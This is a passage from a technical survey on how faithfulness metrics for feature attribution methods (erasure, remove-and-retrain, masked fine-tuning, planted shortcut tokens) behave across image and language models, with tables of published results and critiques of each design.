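Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, try to make altered texts less strange by partly erasing words instead of removing them. In their version of comprehensiveness, a word with an attribution of 0.8 loses about 80 per cent of the numbers in its embedding, chosen at random, and a word with 0.1 loses about 10 per cent. For sufficiency, the words keep those percentages instead. Researchers don't have to decide how many words count as "top".

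They tested this with diagnosticity, Chan and colleagues' comparison with random explanations. On average over five attribution methods and four text datasets, soft erasure raised diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. But diagnosticity fell slightly for comprehensiveness on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, and from 0.385 to 0.294 for sufficiency on AG News.

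Random guessing would score 0.5 on this test, so soft erasure raised two poor metrics to roughly chance level. Some of the gain may also come from the bias of soft scores towards methods with high average attributions. An embedding with most of its numbers set to zero is also unlike the inputs a classifier is trained on. Soft erasure probably reduces this problem, but higher diagnosticity doesn't show that the problem is gone.

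Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran the opposite experiment on tabular data, such as card payment records and email features. They varied the reference input of IG, DeepLIFT and two Shapley-based methods, while the metric always replaced the top features with random noise. No reference input was best in every case. Those based on a constant, blurring, Gaussian noise around the input or the average of training examples generally did well. References drawn uniformly from each feature's range, or placed as far as possible from the input, often did no better than a random ranking. Sturmfels and colleagues had found the uniform reference competitive on images, so advice about reference inputs for one kind of data may not apply to another. Because Haug and colleagues used only one replacement rule, some of their results may reflect which references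 work well when the metric replaces features with noise.

### Language models without a mask token

BERT learned to fill in masked tokens during pretraining, so a mask token is at least an input it saw in training. Decoder-only language models, such as GPT-2 and Llama, learn to predict the next token and often have no mask token, so evaluators have to replace deleted tokens with something else.

The choice of replacement varies widely. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces the top tokens with whitespace characters. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) substitutes other tokens, warns that results depend on this choice, and recommends making identical changes for every method. That is sensible advice, but using the same rule for every method can still favour one of them.

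*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* sets embeddings to zero, then either lets the model recompute its attention weights on the altered text or keeps the weights from the original text. With the original weights, the output changes mainly because content is missing, not because the model shifts its attention. Later layers still receive unfamiliar values, so this separates only part of the reaction to strange input from the effect of losing information.

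Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested whether such texts are out-of-distribution for Gemma-2b, a small decoder-only model from Google. They counted an altered film review as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99 per cent of the original reviews. The table gives the percentage of out-of-distribution reviews for each attribution method used to choose the words, using the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions.

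| Replacement | Gradient | Occlusion | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing the words | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| "Unknown word" token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| Mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Setting attention to the words to zero | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Rewriting by Pythia 1.4B, another language model | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The two rules that worked best for BERT and RoBERTa, masking tokens and blocking attention, do badly here. The first row is an even bigger problem for comparing methods, because the same rule produces strange texts four times as often for KernelSHAP as for the gradient. A difference between their scores could therefore come from the texts as much as from the attributions.

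For a copy of Gemma fine-tuned on the reviews, no replacement put more than 2.3 per cent of reviews outside the limit. This may not show that fine-tuning solves the problem, because the measure probably misses something in the fine-tuned model. By definition, about 1 per cent of the original reviews fall outside the limit, yet with mask tokens the figure was 0.0 per cent for two of the three methods, and reviews full of mask tokens are unlikely to be more ordinary than real ones.

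Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh propose using the rewriting model itself to test attribution methods. The model receives the opposite label and a review with the method's top-ranked 10 per cent of words masked, and it tries to fill the gaps in a way that changes Gemma's prediction. If that fails, they mask another 10 per cent, up to half the text. A method scores well if few words need to change. This avoids part of the husky problem, since the rewriter is instructed to supply evidence for the other label, not to restore the original text. But the test then measures how easily rewriting certain words can reverse a prediction, which is different from how much the prediction depended on them.

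The order of the attribution methods was fairly consistent across three rewriting models, but much less consistent across the other replacement rules. For the fine-tuned Gemma on SST-2, with Pythia 1.4B as the rewriter, the gradient needed 33.5 per cent of the words, occlusion 35.5, KernelSHAP 44.1 and a random ranking 44.6. IG did worse than the random ranking, at 45.7 per cent. However, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed IG with only five points along its path, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300, so this is weak evidence against IG in general.

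### Two replacement rules on seven language models

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared two ways of removing tokens on seven decoder-only models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20 per cent of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding any replacement on a list of tokens that give away the label. They repeated this with 50 random selections of the same size. The method's win rate is the percentage of random selections it beat, and 50 per cent is chance level.

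The largest difference was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI:

| Method | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, tokens from other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Gradient | 83.7 | 83.4 |

In this extreme case, attention narrowly beats the gradient under deletion but does worse than chance when the filler changes. On the short-text datasets, the median gap between the two rules was only 1.7 points, and for Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI the two scores were nearly identical (77.3 and 77.5). Five of the 28 results for attention crossed the 55 per cent mark that Basu and Chakraborty treat as the minimum for positive evidence.

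Deletion tended to give higher win rates than replacement tokens on short texts, but on long IMDB reviews the reverse held for most models. For Llama 3.2, attention's win rate on IMDB was 71.3 with deletion and 91.8 with replacement tokens. Cutting 80 per cent of a long review may leave too little to resemble a normal text.

Basu and Chakraborty describe the replacement tokens as an in-distribution alternative to deletion, which seems optimistic. Their example turns a phrase about a "gorgeous witty seductive movie" into "gorgeous a seductive an", an unusual sequence of ordinary tokens. Blücher and colleagues found a similar problem with patches from other training images. Although each patch was natural, the combination caused the network's confidence to fall steeply.

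Comparing with random selections doesn't remove the influence of the filler either. In a small test with GPT-2 on 100 film reviews, attention had a win rate of 59.8 per cent with deletion, 12.9 per cent with "unknown word" tokens and 13.4 per cent with padding tokens. The random selections were masked with the same filler each time, so the win rate would have stayed near 60 per cent if the filler had harmed every selection equally. Ties, which count as losses, may explain some of the fall because the masked texts produced degenerate outputs. A reader who saw only the padding result would conclude that attention was far worse than chance.

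## Tests that train the model on inputs with features removed

Another way to deal with inputs unlike the training data is to train the model on inputs with features removed. If a classifier has learned from thousands of half-masked reviews and its confidence still falls when a mask token replaces "superb", the lost word is a more likely cause than the mask token. However, the score then applies to the model that received this training, which is often not the model people wanted to explain.

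| Design | Features removed in training | Model that the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove and retrain (ROAR) | Those that the tested attribution method ranks highest | New models trained on what is left |
| Recursive ROAR | The same, with attributions recomputed after each round | A series of new models |
| EVAL-X | Random | A separate evaluator |
| F-Fidelity | Random, up to a fixed share | A fine-tuned copy of the original |
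| Counterfactual training, masked fine-tuning | Random | The classifier itself, if it had this training from the start |

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ROAR for images. It has three steps:

1. Train a network and compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels of each image, from 10 to 90 per cent of them, with the average colour.
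3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

The further accuracy falls, the better the attribution method. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of method, dataset and percentage.

Their best argument for retraining comes from random removal. A ResNet50's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent on intact ImageNet photos to 0.5 per cent when they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels. Networks retrained on such images reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the information was still in the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

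They also ran the opposite test, in which the new networks receive only the top-ranked pixels. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and includes VarGrad (the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image) and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging.

| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 68.20 | **70.38** |
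| Gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad | **10.41** | 53.38 |

Hooker and colleagues conclude from the first column that IG and the gradient are no better than chance and that the last two methods are far better. They consider the second test poor at distinguishing the methods because its scores are closer together. But the second column reverses the order of these five rankings exactly. On the other two datasets, IG and the gradient also beat the last two methods when the networks were given only the top pixels, although the random ranking came last there. Retraining therefore doesn't settle which method is best, because the result still depends on whether features are removed or kept.

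Ranking pixels by signed value accounts for a little of the poor performance of IG and the gradient. It puts strongly negative pixels last, so they remain after the top 90 per cent are removed. Squaring the attributions before ranking made both methods slightly better than random.

The shape of the removed area may explain more. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. A new network can probably learn to infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing object. Consistent with this, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) improved its own method's ROAR result on small images just by smoothing the attribution maps.

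*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) turns this into a general objection. Smoothing a map requires no access to the model, so by the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, it can't add information about the model. Yet such processing often improved ROAR scores, and blurrier maps tended to score better on three image datasets. A higher ROAR score alone is therefore not evidence that a map contains more information about the model.

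### Is the retrained model the right one to test?

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the attributions, but they argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the model didn't use those features or other features contain the same information.

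They support ROAR with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carry information about the label:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

Here $z$, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are random, and the vector $a$ is zero except in its first four entries. They fit a least-squares model and remove features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy falls quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stays level until all 12 are removed. They take the result with retraining to be the correct one.

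But the original model does use the 12 features. All 16 contain the shared noise $\eta$, and the model can subtract it from the first four with the help of the others. The least-squares weights are proportional to

$$a - d\,\frac{d \cdot a}{\lVert d \rVert^2 + 0.01},$$

which is generally not zero where $a$ is zero. The quick fall in accuracy is thus a fact about the model as trained. The level curve is a fact about the data, namely that a new model could manage without those features. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on reference inputs for image explanations, draws the same distinction: AOPC measures one particular model, while ROAR is more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

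Redundant features can make ROAR score the less faithful of two explanations higher. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, $x_3$ is irrelevant, and the model is $f(x) = x_1$. The attributions $(1, 0, 0)$ are right, and $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ wrongly credit $x_2$. If the test removes the two top-ranked features, it removes both $x_1$ and $x_2$ under the second explanation, and the retrained model does no better than chance. Under the first, it removes $x_1$ and either $x_2$ or $x_3$, which are tied. When it removes $x_3$, the retrained model can use $x_2$ and loses no accuracy. Accuracy then falls more for the wrong explanation, so Hooker and colleagues' reply fails in this case.

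### The recursive version for text

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, address redundancy by recomputing the attributions. They mask the top 10 per cent of tokens, retrain the model, compute new attributions from it, mask another 10 per cent, and so on. In the example with two equal features, the model retrained without $x_1$ relies on $x_2$, so a faithful method ranks $x_2$ first and the next round removes it.

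Hooker and colleagues had considered recomputing the attributions but thought it unnecessary for deep networks. Recomputing them did make a difference on text. For one dataset of medical records, only the recursive version showed that the gradient was better than random.

The summary score compares a method's performance curve $p(r)$, where $r$ is the share of tokens masked, with the curve $b(r)$ for random masking:

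$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\,dr}.$$

A score of 0 per cent is no better than random, and a score of 100 per cent means that performance fell immediately to the level it has when every token is masked. Madsen and colleagues tested RoBERTa and an LSTM with attention on eight datasets. The table shows three of them, including bAbI-3, a set of artificial stories with questions.

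| Method | SNLI, LSTM | SNLI, RoBERTa | SST, LSTM | SST, RoBERTa | bAbI-3, LSTM | bAbI-3, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | **36.5** | – | 15.7 | – | **77.7** | – |
| Gradient | 18.7 | 50.7 | 7.6 | 26.1 | 73.0 | **34.0** |
| Gradient times input | −10.7 | 41.0 | 28.0 | 18.6 | 53.9 | 22.4 |
| IG | −13.9 | **56.7** | **37.8** | **32.9** | 25.9 | −27.9 |

On SNLI, IG is the worst method for the LSTM and the best for RoBERTa. On bAbI-3 it is the worst for both models, although the RoBERTa figure is very uncertain. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no method is best in general and that IG often doesn't justify its computation, which was about 50 times that of the gradient.

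They state that the score describes an architecture, not one trained model. Because of the recursion, the second round of attributions also explains a different model from the first. Such results can help someone choose an attribution method for RoBERTa on sentiment data, but they don't show whether the explanations of a particular classifier are faithful.

Retraining can also let the model infer the label from the masks themselves. For example, if a method ranks "bad" highest in negative reviews, the test masks it there but leaves it in positive ones, so the retrained model can learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. RoBERTa's performance on bAbI-3 rose slightly at 60 per cent masking, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to this effect. They argue that it can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. It should therefore not make a method falsely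 appear to beat random masking, but one method could still score higher than another because its masks reveal less.

### A separate evaluator trained on random masks

If the new models see only the features that a method selects, the same leak makes the method look better. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with L2X, which trains a selector network, which picks features, together with a predictor network, which classifies the input from those features alone. On images of handwritten digits, the predictor was right 96.0 per cent of the time from a single pixel. The selector had in effect recognised the digit and encoded its answer in the pixel's position. Retraining on these one-pixel images would not reveal this, because a new network could learn the same code.

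EVAL-X uses a single evaluator model for all attribution methods. During training, each feature of each input has a 50 per cent chance of being removed, regardless of what the input contains. The pattern of removed features therefore carries no information about the label, and the evaluator has to learn from the features that remain. In theory, the ideal evaluator gives the true probability of each label given any subset of features.

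| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | **96.0** | 11.4 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | **86.7** |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |

L2X falls from first place to roughly the level of guessing among ten digits. This drop is stronger evidence than the lead of REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' own method, which comes partly from training its predictor on the same random masks as EVAL-X. The experiments cover images and synthetic data but no text. Hsia and colleagues later showed that encoding the label can still inflate EVAL-X scores.

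Hase and colleagues object that the evaluator is a separate model, so its scores may not reflect what the original classifier used. One could instead train the evaluator to reproduce the classifier's predictions, as Jethani and colleagues' definitions allow. But such an evaluator, if ideal, gives the classifier's average prediction over the possible values of the removed features. In Picard and colleagues' husky photo, the evaluator could infer the deleted snow from the snow that remains, so a faithful attribution would still get a poor score.

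### Fine-tuning a copy

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to the original model than ROAR does by fine-tuning a copy of the classifier on randomly masked inputs, with at most a fixed share of the features removed. The test then removes a random part of the top-ranked features, never more than that share, so the copy is not tested on inputs sparser than its training data. The same copy can be used to test every attribution method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

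To check the metric, they replace increasing amounts of one explanation with noise. A good metric should rank the resulting versions from least to most noisy. They report the agreement as a correlation, where −1 is perfect when the test removes the top features. The explanations in this table come from SmoothGrad with squared gradients and from Grad-CAM, which draws smooth heat maps from a network's later layers. The images are from the CIFAR-100 dataset.

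| Metric | SmoothGrad, squared | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 |
| Partial removal, no fine-tuning | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 |

With Grad-CAM, ROAR ranked the versions almost exactly backwards, and even F-Fidelity was far from perfect. The ROAR result is hard to reconcile with Song and colleagues' finding, since noise should normally make a smooth map less blurry and lower its score. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the masks leaked information or that the retrained networks did not converge. A smooth mask that follows an object's outline could reveal what the object is.

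On text, fine-tuning the copy made no visible difference. Ordinary removal and F-Fidelity both recovered the order almost perfectly for an LSTM on film reviews and yes-or-no questions. Zheng and colleagues therefore prefer the simpler metrics for models that tolerate missing words, and suggest testing for this tolerance by measuring accuracy under random masking.

This is less reassuring than it sounds because the test, like Chan and colleagues' comparison with random numbers, never compares two real methods with each other.

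### Counterfactual training of the classifier

Hase and colleagues train the classifier to handle missing words. For every text in a training batch, they add a masked copy with the same label and a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens left visible. Users then deploy and explain this same classifier rather than a substitute model.

Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between replacement rules nearly disappeared. The largest reported difference was 2.23 points, between blocking attention and using zero vectors with 80 per cent of the tokens removed.

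The training also changed which methods scored best on SNLI. The table gives sufficiency in percentage points of confidence, where lower is better. Anchors searches for a small set of words that almost always determines the prediction. Random search tries many random selections and keeps the one with the best score. Parallel local search improves a selection by repeatedly trying small changes.

| Method | Standard training | Counterfactual training |
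|---|---|---|
| Parallel local search | **−1.65** | **14.16** |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 |
| IG | 43.76 | 32.91 |

Anchors beats LIME on the standard models but loses to it after counterfactual training. Both gaps exceed the 95 per cent margins of about 2 points on each score. LIME rises from seventh to fourth of the eight methods compared.

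This reversal is an exception. On the other four datasets in the same comparison, LIME had better sufficiency than Anchors under both kinds of training, and on SNLI the ranking by comprehensiveness barely changed. Hase and colleagues also reran every method on each set of models, so the explanations changed along with the scores. The experiment shows that training can change which method scores best, but it doesn't show that the standard score was wrong for the standard model.

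On the standard models, random search found selections that left the classifier slightly more confident than the full text did. After counterfactual training, its best selections left the classifier 15 points less confident. Hase and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar fragments, which often push a standard model's confidence towards 0 or 1 and so make good scores easy to find. Worse scores after counterfactual training are therefore not a reason to prefer a standard model as easier to explain.

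### Models built so that faithfulness can be measured

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extend this idea to any amount of masking. They leave half of each batch intact and mask a random share of each remaining text, from none to all of it. They then run the recursive test without retraining the model, repeatedly masking the top tokens and recomputing the attributions.

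They also test whether the masked texts are still unfamiliar to the network, by comparing its internal activity on them with its activity on randomly masked validation texts. With masked fine-tuning, the masked texts from every attribution method generally passed, except on a few datasets at 100 per cent masking. Passing means only that the test found no sign that a text was unfamiliar.

The next table compares RACU scores for RoBERTa with those from recursive ROAR. All these rankings ignore the sign of the attributions.

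| Method | SST-2, recursive ROAR | SST-2, masked fine-tuning | bAbI-2, recursive ROAR | bAbI-2, masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 26.1 | 40.4 | **57.8** | 96.3 |
| Gradient times input | 18.6 | 23.5 | 48.1 | 92.0 |
| IG | **32.9** | 45.3 | 42.0 | **98.3** |
| Occlusion | – | **54.9** | – | 96.3 |

The first three methods stay in the same order on SST-2. On bAbI-2, IG moves from last to nearly tied for first. The two designs test different models, and leaked labels may have lowered the ROAR scores, so the higher scores alone are not enough to conclude that masked fine-tuning made the explanations more faithful. Madsen and colleagues did not score the same methods without masked fine-tuning because they consider the metric invalid on texts unfamiliar to the model.

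Most rankings that use the sign scored much higher on SST-2: 105.6 for IG, 171.3 for occlusion and 187.3 for Zhou and Shah's beam search. But signed gradient times input scored −12.2. Scores can exceed 100 because removing only the words that support the correct label can push the model towards the opposite label, which is worse than having no words at all.

Occlusion and beam search both mask tokens, as the metric does, and Madsen and colleagues expected them to outperform other methods for this reason. Beam search also optimises the metric directly. Training on masked texts can bring masked inputs into the model's training distribution, but it can't remove the advantage of a method that shares the metric's definition of importance.

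### Classifiers already in use

These two designs avoid the objection to substitute models only if developers adopt them before deployment. On 16 datasets, masked fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on complete texts, though it took up to about twice as many passes through the training data and sometimes failed to converge for the larger RoBERTa on two bAbI tasks. The main obstacle may be that companies tend to choose off-the-shelf models and think about interpretability later, as Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) observe in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*.

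One can fine-tune a copy of a classifier already in use, but equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that the copy relies on the same words. In the example where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, $f(x) = x_1$ already uses all the information in the complete data. Training with features randomly removed favors a model that can use $x_2$ when $x_1$ is missing. The new model may give the same answer as the original on every complete input but lose nothing when a metric removes $x_1$, on which the original depended entirely. This may partly explain why random search's comprehensiveness fell on all five datasets in Hase and colleagues' main comparison, by up to 24 points.

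## Tests where the important words are known in advance

Training on inputs with missing words produces a classifier that may differ from the one people wanted explained. Another kind of test removes no words. Researchers add a made-up token that determines the label to the training data, check that the trained classifier uses the token, and see whether an attribution method ranks it first. Because they already know which token matters, the metric needs no replacement rule. The attribution method may still need a filler or a reference input, and this test can show how much that choice affects the ranking.

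### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out a protocol for text. They use three kinds of shortcut, built from tokens that never occur in the original data:

- Single token: one marker means label 0 and another means label 1.
- Token in context: the markers count only if a third special token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: the text contains both markers, and whichever comes first gives the label.

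The protocol then has four steps:

1. Sample texts from the dataset, insert the shortcut at random positions, and give each text the label that the shortcut dictates, whatever the text originally expressed. Adding these texts makes the training data 20 per cent larger.
2. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same architecture on the original data.
3. Run both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The first classifier should be right almost every time and the second about half the time.
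4. Compute attributions for the first classifier and see where the planted tokens come in each ranking.

For the two-token shortcuts, they also insert one of the tokens alone into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the classifier does not treat every text with a strange token as a special case.

They did this for LSTM and BERT classifiers on three datasets: SST2 (film reviews of about 20 tokens), IMDB (reviews about ten times as long) and Toxicity (Wikipedia comments, 9 per cent of them toxic). Over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, accuracy on the planted texts was at least 99.7 per cent for BERT and 99.8 per cent for the LSTM, while the classifiers trained without shortcuts all scored 50 per cent. Training on the planted data lowered accuracy on ordinary test texts by an average of 0.6 points or less. Sarpong and Commey point out that these results are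 evidence of what the model relies on, which human annotations can't provide.

Bastings and colleagues report two scores. Precision is the share of planted tokens that a method ranks first when one token is planted, or in the top two otherwise. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one must go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If a marker is planted in "A superb and moving film" and a method ranks "superb" first and the marker second, precision is 0 and the rank is 2.

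### What the methods found

Each cell gives precision for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. The gradient norm is the length of each word's gradient, which is the plain gradient score defined at the start.

| Model | Method | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
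| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| BERT | IG, zero reference | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| BERT | IG, mask reference | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |
| LSTM | Gradient norm | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
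| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |
| LSTM | IG, zero reference | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.99 / 0.67 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 |

The gradient norm is nearly perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it typically finds only one token of a pair. Gradient times input does well on most of the LSTM tests and badly on BERT. Success with a single token also doesn't carry over to harder shortcuts. On the LSTM trained on IMDB, gradient times input falls from 1.00 to 0.35 when the shortcut needs two tokens instead of one. These figures come from one trained copy of each model, so small differences mean little.

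The details of a method can matter as much as the choice of method. Averaging the signed entries of BERT's gradient, instead of taking its length, cut precision to between 0.34 and 0.46.

Ranking tokens by signed score may also favour the gradient norm, which is never negative. Gradient times input, IG and LIME can give a planted token a large negative score and so rank it last. This probably happened in the IMDB case above, where it took an average of 212 steps down the gradient times input ranking to find both tokens, against 161 for a random ranking. A large negative score still distinguishes a token from unimportant ones, and ranking by absolute size would have placed it near the top.

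### How far the reference input moves IG

The next table gives IG's mean rank on BERT, with the shortcuts in the same order. The best possible ranks are 1, 2 and 2, and the gradient norm achieved them on all three datasets.

| Reference input | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 16 / 17 / 24 | 105 / 213 / 190 | 33 / 88 / 69 |
| Mask token | 2 / 13 / 6 | 1 / 110 / 82 | 4 / 63 / 40 |
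| Padding token | 4 / 18 / 14 | 120 / 243 / 141 | 3 / 92 / 31 |

In the single-token test on IMDB, the planted token ranks first with the mask reference, 105th with zero and 120th with padding. The classifier and texts are the same in all three cases, so the difference comes from the reference input alone. A deletion metric would have mixed this effect with the effect of the filler that replaces deleted tokens.

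The mask token is the best of the three in most cases, but for single tokens on SST2, padding has a precision of 0.79 against 0.71 for the mask. The LSTM has no mask token. For the token in context, its zero vector scores higher than an "unknown word" token on Toxicity (0.95 against 0.71) and lower on SST2 (0.72 against 0.87).

On BERT, IG from zero has exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine cases, even with 1,000 points along the path. Bastings and colleagues note the match without explaining it. A likely cause is that BERT rescales every token's vector to a standard size before its first attention layer. Shrinking all the vectors by a factor $\alpha$ then leaves the output unchanged, $f(\alpha x) = f(x)$, and differentiating both sides gives

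$$\nabla_n f(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\nabla_n f(x).$$

Every gradient on the path is a multiple of the gradient at the actual text, so averaging them can't change the ranking. If this is right, the zero vector never acts as "no information" for BERT, because the model's output stays the same until the path reaches zero. With the mask reference, it matters a lot whether IG explains the probability or the raw score the model computes it from (0.27 against 0.69 for single tokens on Toxicity). With the zero reference it makes no difference, which also fits this explanation, because neither quantity would change along the path.

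LIME is similarly sensitive to the token it uses to replace removed words. In the token-in-context test on SST2, its precision on BERT was 0.88 with the "unknown word" token and 0.62 with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT had seen the "unknown word" token during fine-tuning but not the mask token.

### Did the classifier use the whole shortcut?

High accuracy shows that a classifier uses some of the planted cue, but not necessarily all of it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge, and it classified both correctly. It was still always right when shown only the edge objects, but did no better than chance when shown only the central ones. An answer key that marked the central objects as important would have been wrong for this network.

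The accuracy check for the two-token shortcuts has the same gap. Every text in the planted test set contains both tokens, so a classifier that used only the first one would also score 100 per cent. The ordinary texts with a lone token discourage this in training, but the check does not rule it out. If the LSTM had learned such a rule, the gradient norm's precision of 0.5 would correctly describe it. This seems unlikely for the LSTM on Toxicity, where IG put 95 per cent of the planted tokens in the top two. Running the classifier on texts with only one of the tokens would show whether it relies on both.

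In about half of the planted texts, the review's own sentiment agrees with the marker, so removing the marker might change nothing. This is less of a worry because Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated the test with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label.

### A network with weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues set the network's weights by hand instead of training it, so that they can be certain which pixels matter. The network counts the pixels of several known colours and picks the most common one. The images show coloured patches on a nearly black background, whose red, green and blue values are each 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. Pixels of the winning colour count for the prediction, pixels of the other patch colours count against it, and the background is irrelevant. To imitate a trained network's reaction to unfamiliar input, extra units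 respond to any colour outside the design, including pure black, and disturb the count.

A method passes the test if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall against the known answer, is at least 0.5. IG and occlusion both passed with the true background colour as the baseline and failed with black, although the two colours look almost the same to a person.

IG succeeds here partly because of how the test is designed. IG always gives zero to a feature that equals its reference input, which here means every background pixel. All the other pixels are relevant, so IG can't highlight an irrelevant one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a slightly wrong reference can ruin IG than that the right one makes IG faithful. Photographs and texts rarely have a background that the model is known to ignore.

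Zhang and colleagues also scored eight methods with insertion and deletion, using black as the filler. IG came seventh against the known answer (counting only pixels that support the prediction) and first on both insertion and deletion. IBA, a method that masks activity inside the network, came second against the known answer, seventh on insertion and last on deletion. This version of IG apparently started from black as well, the same colour as the metric's filler, which is the match that gives IG the best possible score on a linear model. (The paper's appendix is inconsistent here: its list of settings gives the true background, but its discussion of the results gives black.)

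Calculated from the paper's printed ranks for all eight methods, the correlations with the known answer are −0.36 for insertion and −0.19 for deletion. The paper reports 0.02 and 0.47, which do not follow from those ranks. With either set of figures, a better insertion rank did not indicate that a method was right.

The metrics did much better on a second hand-built network, which counts white pixels on a black background. With black as the filler and scores adapted to that task, insertion and deletion correlated with the known answer at 0.94 and 0.98. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that these metrics can work when the filler is neutral for the model.

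### Texts with nothing to find

Another kind of test removes all cues instead of planting one. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) generated strings of 20 tokens, such as random sequences of full stops and commas, and assigned the labels at random. They fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT on these strings ten times each, and the classifiers performed at chance level, as expected. For each of six attribution methods, the researchers recorded which position and which token ranked first. Without bias, every position would rank first equally often.

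They measure the departure from this even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for position on the strings of full stops and commas:

| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| IG | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |

On ModernBERT, the gradient method was strongly biased towards the start of the text. Averaged over methods, ModernBERT had less positional bias than BERT on two of the three artificial datasets and the same on the third, but BERT had less bias towards particular tokens on all three. The methods that differed most from the others also tended to be the furthest from an even spread.

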